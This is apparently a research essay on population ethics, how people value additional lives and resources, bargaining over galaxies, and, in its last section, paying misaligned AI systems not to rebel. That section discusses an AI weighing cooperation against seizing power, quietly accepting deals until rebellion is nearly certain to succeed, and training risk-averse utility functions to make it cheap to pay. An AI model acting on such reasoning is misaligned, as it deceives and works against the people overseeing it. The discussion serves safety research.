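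By contrast, the preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose. This fits the moral views in which concern for good lives levels off but concern about misery doesn't.

A minority may also have linear preferences that the averages don't show. Ratings in the billion-person comparison were spread about as widely as if participants had chosen evenly among all seven points, so many must have favoured the larger population. In a 2017 paper by the economist Spears, participants ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people. According to Caviola and colleagues, 46% thought the larger population better when everyone had an excellent life, and 35% when everyone had a good one. These people need not have linear preferences, since anyone whose concern has not yet reached a ceiling would also favour the larger population.

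Caviola and colleagues also asked 175 people how much better or worse a world would become if one extremely happy person were added to it. The average rating was 5.64 for an empty world and 4.74 for a world of ten billion people with neutral lives, where 4 meant no better or worse. The additional life seemed to matter less in the populated world, as it does to an altruist with curved values. But a seven-point scale can't show how much less. Someone who would give up the same amount to add the person to either world might still choose a lower number for the populated one, because one person among ten billion looks like a small change.

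Most people in this study were willing to say whether a world would be better with another person in it. The study excluded only seven participants from its analysis for finding the question senseless or being unable to answer it. But Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the research for The Unjournal, expects people's views about adding happy lives to depend strongly on which populations they have to choose between.

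### Average happiness and linear preferences

When total happiness was equal, people preferred the smaller, happier population. For example, they preferred 4,000 people with a happiness of 60, on a scale from −100 to 100, to 6,000 people with a happiness of 40. In another study, most participants preferred 1,000 people at 100 to a billion people at 50.

Many of these people's answers are consistent with linear preferences, even if they seem to show concern for quality and not scale. Suppose someone scores each life as its happiness minus 70, where 70 is a critical level of the kind that Blackorby and colleagues allow. A thousand people at happiness 100 then score 30,000. A hundred thousand people score 2 million if they are at 90, zero at 70 and −2 million at 50. This person would choose the larger population in the first case, be close to indifferent in the second and choose the smaller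 in the third. Caviola and colleagues found this pattern in the average answers of 461 people. An owner with these values would still want a second galaxy as much as the first, provided that people there could be happier than 70.

A critical level doesn't explain all of the results. Participants tended to think that a world of 1,000 people in extreme misery, at −100, would be better if it also contained 1,000 people at −10, whose lives were also not worth living. Adding these people raises average welfare but lowers the total, and subtracting a positive critical level for each person lowers it further. A critical level also doesn't explain why people preferred one billion happy people to ten billion equally happy ones.

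Trouble with arithmetic may explain some of the answers. Only 47% of participants could say that the populations of 4,000 and 6,000 had the same total happiness or unhappiness, but the result was the same among those who calculated correctly. Telling participants to think long and hard, instead of following their first reaction, moved their answers somewhat towards the larger total. Even then, they preferred 1,000 people at 100 to a billion at 50.

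In the study of additions to an existing population, 7% to 16% of participants gave the strongest possible answer in favour of the better total, depending on how happy or unhappy the added people were. 17% to 40% gave the strongest possible answer in favour of the better average. These figures don't show how many people have linear preferences, since each describes a single choice between 1,000 and 2,000 people. But they suggest that people differ widely, and the ownership argument requires only a minority with linear preferences.

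### Gambling with lives

Choices between a sure rescue and a risky one are closer to the choices that galaxy owners would face. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so someone with linear preferences over lives would be indifferent, but 72% of participants chose the certain rescue.

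Other participants read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. These are the same two programmes, but 78% of this group chose the gamble, which would imply superlinear preferences over lives if the first group's choices imply sublinear ones.

The participants were deciding about strangers, so the wish to protect their own lives can't explain the result, as it can when people refuse to gamble with power over themselves. But the experiment is weak evidence of how curved anyone's preferences are, because even someone who values saving N people at N^0.9, which is nearly linear, would choose the certain rescue in the first version and switch to the gamble if its chance of success rose from 33% to 38%.

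Framing could also affect choices about galaxies. An owner who thinks of empty galaxies as normal might see settling one as a gain, and prefer one settled galaxy for certain to a gamble on two or more. An owner who thinks of every empty galaxy as trillions of lives lost might take the gamble. The way advisers describe the choice could then influence it as much as the owner's values do.

### How donors respond to price

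Forethought remarks, without giving data, that people rarely give much more after learning that some charities are far more effective. Experiments with matching gifts provide some data, because a match lowers the price of helping. If a sponsor adds a dollar for every dollar someone gives, the donor pays half as much for the same amount of help.

In a 2007 paper, the economists Dean Karlan and John List tested whether people give more when their donations are matched. They sent letters to about 50,000 previous donors to an American non-profit organisation. Some letters offered no match, while others offered one, two or three dollars for each dollar donated. Offering a match raised the average donation per letter, excluding the matching money, by 19%. But donors gave no more with the larger matches than with the one-for-one match, even though a three-for-one match provides the organisation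 with twice as much for each dollar donated.

A linear preference at the point of spending would produce a far bigger response. Suppose a donor has $50,000 and gives $50 of it to a charity, with logarithmic utility for her own spending and a linear preference for the charity. If a match halves the price of helping, she should halve her own spending and give about $25,000. Even if she partly doubted the match, perhaps because she thought the sponsor would give the money anyway, she should still increase her gift many times over.

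Donors with fixed-fraction budgets would ignore the price of giving. That fits the lack of any response to larger matches, but not the 19% increase. The match may have signaled that the cause was good, or given donors a reason to give now rather than later. Either way, the donors behaved as though they wanted to have contributed, with little regard for how much their contribution achieved. The experiment could still have missed a very weak linear preference.

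### From birds to galaxies

The largest population in these experiments was ten billion, while a single star could support at least 10¹⁵ lives on Bostrom and colleagues' figures. If people want no more than a few million happy lives in the universe, even one star is more than they need. But participants judged how large one civilisation should be, and the question didn't specify whether other people existed elsewhere. Someone might dislike a civilisation of ten billion for the same reason that they dislike large cities, and still want a million separate civilisations of a comfortable size. An owner who settled a second galaxy would add new societies rather than crowd more people into an existing one.

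Surveys about space are even less relevant to whether people value scale. Global Strategy Group's *The Next Frontier* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American voters, found that most were comfortable with present spending on space and hesitant to increase it without a compelling reason. *What do citizens expect from space?* reports that most citizens in several countries prioritize activities with an immediate benefit on Earth, such as monitoring the climate or watching for asteroids. In a June 2026 Napolitan News poll, 35% of voters thought that colonies on the Moon or Mars were at least somewhat likely within 50 years. People who answer such questions are thinking about taxes and technology in their own lifetimes, so their answers don't show what they think should happen to distant galaxies.

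The participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments typically received less than 50 cents each, and those told to reflect did so during an online survey. Owners of galaxies might think for centuries, with advisers who could explain what a billion lives would be like. Unlike the participants, they would also have satisfied most of their other wants. Researchers could imitate that last condition by asking people to imagine that they and everyone they love already have all they could wish for, and that they still own an empty galaxy. Filling it with happy people, leaving it empty or giving it to a stranger would then require no sacrifice. Offering a second galaxy in exchange for a small favour would help to separate those who think like Omar from those who think like Ruth.

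## What linear spending would mean for bargains between groups and with AI systems

If most owners resemble Ruth, people with very different values can all get nearly everything they want. If most resemble Omar, those people largely have to divide up what there is, and the share each group holds before bargaining begins matters much more.

### When one group has enough

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society in which most people have fairly common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a similar example where environmentalists keep Earth and utilitarians settle distant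 galaxies.

Suppose the utilitarians start with a claim to 1% of everything. If they trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's share of all other galaxies, their holdings grow almost a hundredfold, and the majority gives up only resources it had no use for. Unlike the near-far swap, this exchange doesn't depend on anyone fearing that the distant galaxies are occupied.

### When both groups want everything

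Two groups with linear preferences that want the same resources can't gain by trading galaxies. If each owns half of the resources, each achieves half of what it could have achieved with all of them.

Groups with linear preferences can still trade if they value different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that some groups might want star systems with habitable rocky planets, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Suppose there are 100 systems of each kind, and each group values its favourite kind at 1 per system and the other kind at 0.1. A group with half of each kind has 55 units of value. If the groups swap so that each owns all of its favourites, each has 100.

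The other possibility is a use of resources that serves both views at once. One group might care only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, and they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Let a and b be the fractions of each group's best possible result that the shared society achieves with the same resources. Both groups can gain only if

a + b > 1.

If a and b are both 0.8 and each group owns half of all resources, each group's result rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when they put everything into the shared society. If one group owns 90%, the two groups can put half of all resources into the shared society and leave the rest to the larger group. The larger group still gets 0.9, and the smaller one gets 0.4 instead of 0.1.

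Two equal groups can at most double their results in this way. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred groups would need a use of resources that is nearly the best possible for each of them, and Forethought doubts that one usually exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little gain even for two groups, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific. Someone who wants people to be happy and someone who wants them to get what they prefer both favour good health today. With better technology, the first might create beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a waste. Groups that look similar may have the least to offer each other. Two people who want different gods worshipped have no obvious compromise, but either could probably make a deal with an environmentalist.

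The timing of a bargain also matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with both sublinear and linear preferences might settle for little now but demand much more once they are rich. For example, a person who values their first galaxy at 1 and each further galaxy at 1/2,000 might bargain with Omar over 1,000 galaxies. If neither owns anything yet, Nash bargaining gives this person one galaxy and Omar 999. If the person already has one galaxy and they bargain over the other 999, each gets half of them. Omar therefore gets about twice as much if they bargain before the person is rich.

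Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that spending even a small fraction of resources on carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value, according to views that give bad things more weight than good ones.

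### How many linear owners would be altruists

If linear groups gain little from trade, altruists' influence depends on their share of the resources that linear owners hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. They weigh the unusual altruism of the very few people who have values on a cosmic scale today against the possibility that reflection and great wealth will give many other people linear preferences.

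If one person in a thousand were an altruist, and everyone without linear preferences sold or gave away their distant galaxies, altruists could end up with about 1% of those galaxies instead of 0.1%. They would have to share that 1% among themselves, and they disagree widely about what is good.

The guess also implies an unstated limit on how many people can have linear preferences. If altruists are ten times as common among linear people as in the whole population, then linear preferences are ten times as common among altruists as in the whole population. Since at most 100% of altruists can have linear preferences, at most 10% of all people can have them. This is hard to reconcile with the budget argument, on which great wealth makes almost anyone with a faint linear preference spend like a linear owner. If half of all people came to have linear preferences, altruists could be at most twice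 as common among them as in the whole population.

### Funding what everyone values a little

Forethought's 2026 essay proposes a different kind of bargain, in which owners with linear preferences would stop spending on idiosyncratic goods, which only the buyer values, and together fund a consensus good, which everyone values at least slightly. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. If they all switch to flourishing civilisations, each gets a million galaxies of the consensus good instead of one galaxy of simulations, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

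The essay works through a case with 10 billion people and $100 trillion, using the formula √x + 0.025y + (5×10⁻¹²)g. Here x is a person's spending on basic goods, y is their spending on self-simulations and g is everyone's total spending on the consensus good.

| Case | Basic goods | Self-simulations | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
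| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With equal shares, each person has $10,000. Without coordination, each person spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on self-simulations, as in the earlier budget example, and nobody buys the consensus good.

If everyone agrees to contribute equally, each dollar a person gives up means $10 billion goes to the consensus good, which is worth 0.05 units of utility to them. That is twice the value of a dollar of self-simulations, so they stop buying those. They also cut their spending on basic goods to $100, where another dollar is worth 0.05. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

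With fewer than 5 billion people, the agreement would not be worth making. Forethought tentatively considers it quite plausible that people will value idiosyncratic goods only a few thousand or a few million times as much as consensus goods. Much smaller groups could then gain from an agreement.

The agreement also depends on people giving more when their gifts are matched. Each person in effect receives a ten-billion-to-one match, but the donors in Karlan and List's experiment gave no more for a three-for-one match than for a one-for-one match. People who spend fixed fractions of their budgets wouldn't change their spending whatever the match.

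Joint funding also does not necessarily go to what most people value. If a nationalist values benefits to their own country 100 times as much as benefits to the world, they would rather make an agreement with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people everywhere. People might jointly fund something worthless or cruel, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

### Free-riding

Everyone in the example would prefer to let the others pay. A person who secretly kept their $9,900 contribution could spend $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on self-simulations while still enjoying almost all of the consensus good. Their utility would be 755, compared with 505 for those who paid. If everyone did the same, each person's utility would fall back to 260.

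Governments solve this problem today by taxing people. Forethought initially hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts work instead, but came to doubt it. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes the temptation to free-ride, since any refusal cancels it. But one stubborn or confused person can block the whole project. If only 90% have to sign, each person has to guess whether their signature will be needed.

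The essay models this with 1,000 people who value the consensus good 1% as much as their own. In equilibrium, each person signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract takes effect about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the consensus good at 0.001%, the chance that the contract takes effect is one in 100,000, although each signatory would get a benefit worth $900 for $1. If they value it at 0.1%, the chance is 99%. The model covers only one round of signing. Contracts with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, might do better.

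Advanced technology could also make free-riding easier. If people expect to be asked to pay for whatever they care about, some might alter their own minds to stop caring about something and let others fund it.

Forethought suggests that people could avoid free-riding by treating their own choices as evidence about what similar people elsewhere in a very large universe will choose. On this reasoning, someone who buys simulations of herself should expect those people to buy simulations of themselves, which are worthless to her. If she funds the consensus good, she should expect them to fund it too. Even a single ruler would have this reason to contribute. But the argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on the existence of people nobody has observed.

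### When one ruler funds more than a crowd

Joint funding seems to favour spreading wealth widely, but this depends on the shape of people's preferences. In Forethought's main examples with sublinear preferences, a coordinated crowd spends the most on the consensus good and an uncoordinated crowd spends the least. A single ruler spends an amount in between, because one person's private wants are satisfied sooner than a whole population's.

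The order can change if private wants saturate completely. Suppose each person's utility is

min(1, x) + kg,

where k is less than 1. Let there be 1,000 people and 10,000 units of resources, with k equal to 0.0005. A ruler keeps one unit and spends 9,999 on the consensus good. In a coordinated crowd, a person who gives up one unit gets 1,000 units of the consensus good, which are worth only 0.5 to them. Everyone therefore satisfies their own wants first, and the crowd spends 9,000.

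If k were 0.002, those 1,000 units would be worth 2, so the crowd would give all 10,000 units and outspend the ruler. The ruler's advantage also matters less as wealth grows. With 10 million units and the original k, the ruler spends 9,999,999 and the crowd 9,999,000, a difference of about 0.01%, and the ruler gains it only by leaving 999 people with nothing. A ruler who also has a stronger linear preference for simulations of themselves spends nothing on the consensus good, as in the $100 trillion case.

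### Paying AI systems not to rebel

Some parties to future bargains may be AI systems. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill consider a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It can cooperate with people in return for resources, or rebel and perhaps seize everything. If it values resources linearly and a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate.

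One proposal is to train AI systems to have the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI would make the same choices between gambles however rich it was. Utility can never exceed 1, so these are saturating preferences.

The table shows the smallest payment that would persuade an AI to give up a 50% chance of a galaxy worth $10²⁵, if failure would leave it with nothing.

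| Utility function | If the AI is sure people will pay | If it thinks there is a 51% chance |
|---|---|---|
| w (linear) | 50% of the galaxy | 98% of the galaxy |
| √w | 25% of the galaxy | 96% of the galaxy |
| ln(w + 1) | $3.2 trillion | 32% of the galaxy |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | $69 | $394 |

Sublinear preferences alone do not make an AI cheap to pay. With logarithmic utility, the AI's price still depends on how much it could gain by rebelling, and rises enormously if the AI doubts it will be paid. With the proposed utility function, the price hardly depends on the size of the universe. Some payment will be enough whenever the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully, but the amount depends on both probabilities. If the AI sees a 51% chance of being paid and a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, the price is $394, or about 10 cents a day if it discounts future income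 at 10% a year. Such an AI would also be very reluctant to invest in risky assets, so it would be unlikely to build up a large fortune.

Critics object that a risk-averse AI might do nothing, or accept payments, until it was almost certain that a rebellion would succeed. A linear AI might rebel early and fail, which would give people much stronger evidence of the danger than an AI that quietly took a deal. But people would be relying on those early rebellions to fail. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning. They hope that earlier, weaker systems will reveal their real goals in return for payment and help make later ones safe. An AI with the proposed preferences and a guaranteed $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%, which could leave time for such work. But a very cautious AI might refuse deals if it thought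 revealing its goals was risky.

The other uncertainty is whether training would produce these preferences. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, then tested it on gambles with astronomically large stakes. Thornley and MacAskill report that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

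Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to follow a written description of a risk-averse character. The models became more cautious, but the training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about saving lives or another person's money. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. Thornley co-wrote both experimental papers, so neither is an independent test of his proposal.

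Existing models are far less cautious than the proposal requires. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that, at the lowest stakes, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk. At stakes of $10 million, they would give up roughly 15%. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to linear at every scale. An AI with the proposed preferences would accept $70 instead of a coin toss for $10 million. Researchers can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world, so they will have to infer what it would do from choices with much lower stakes.
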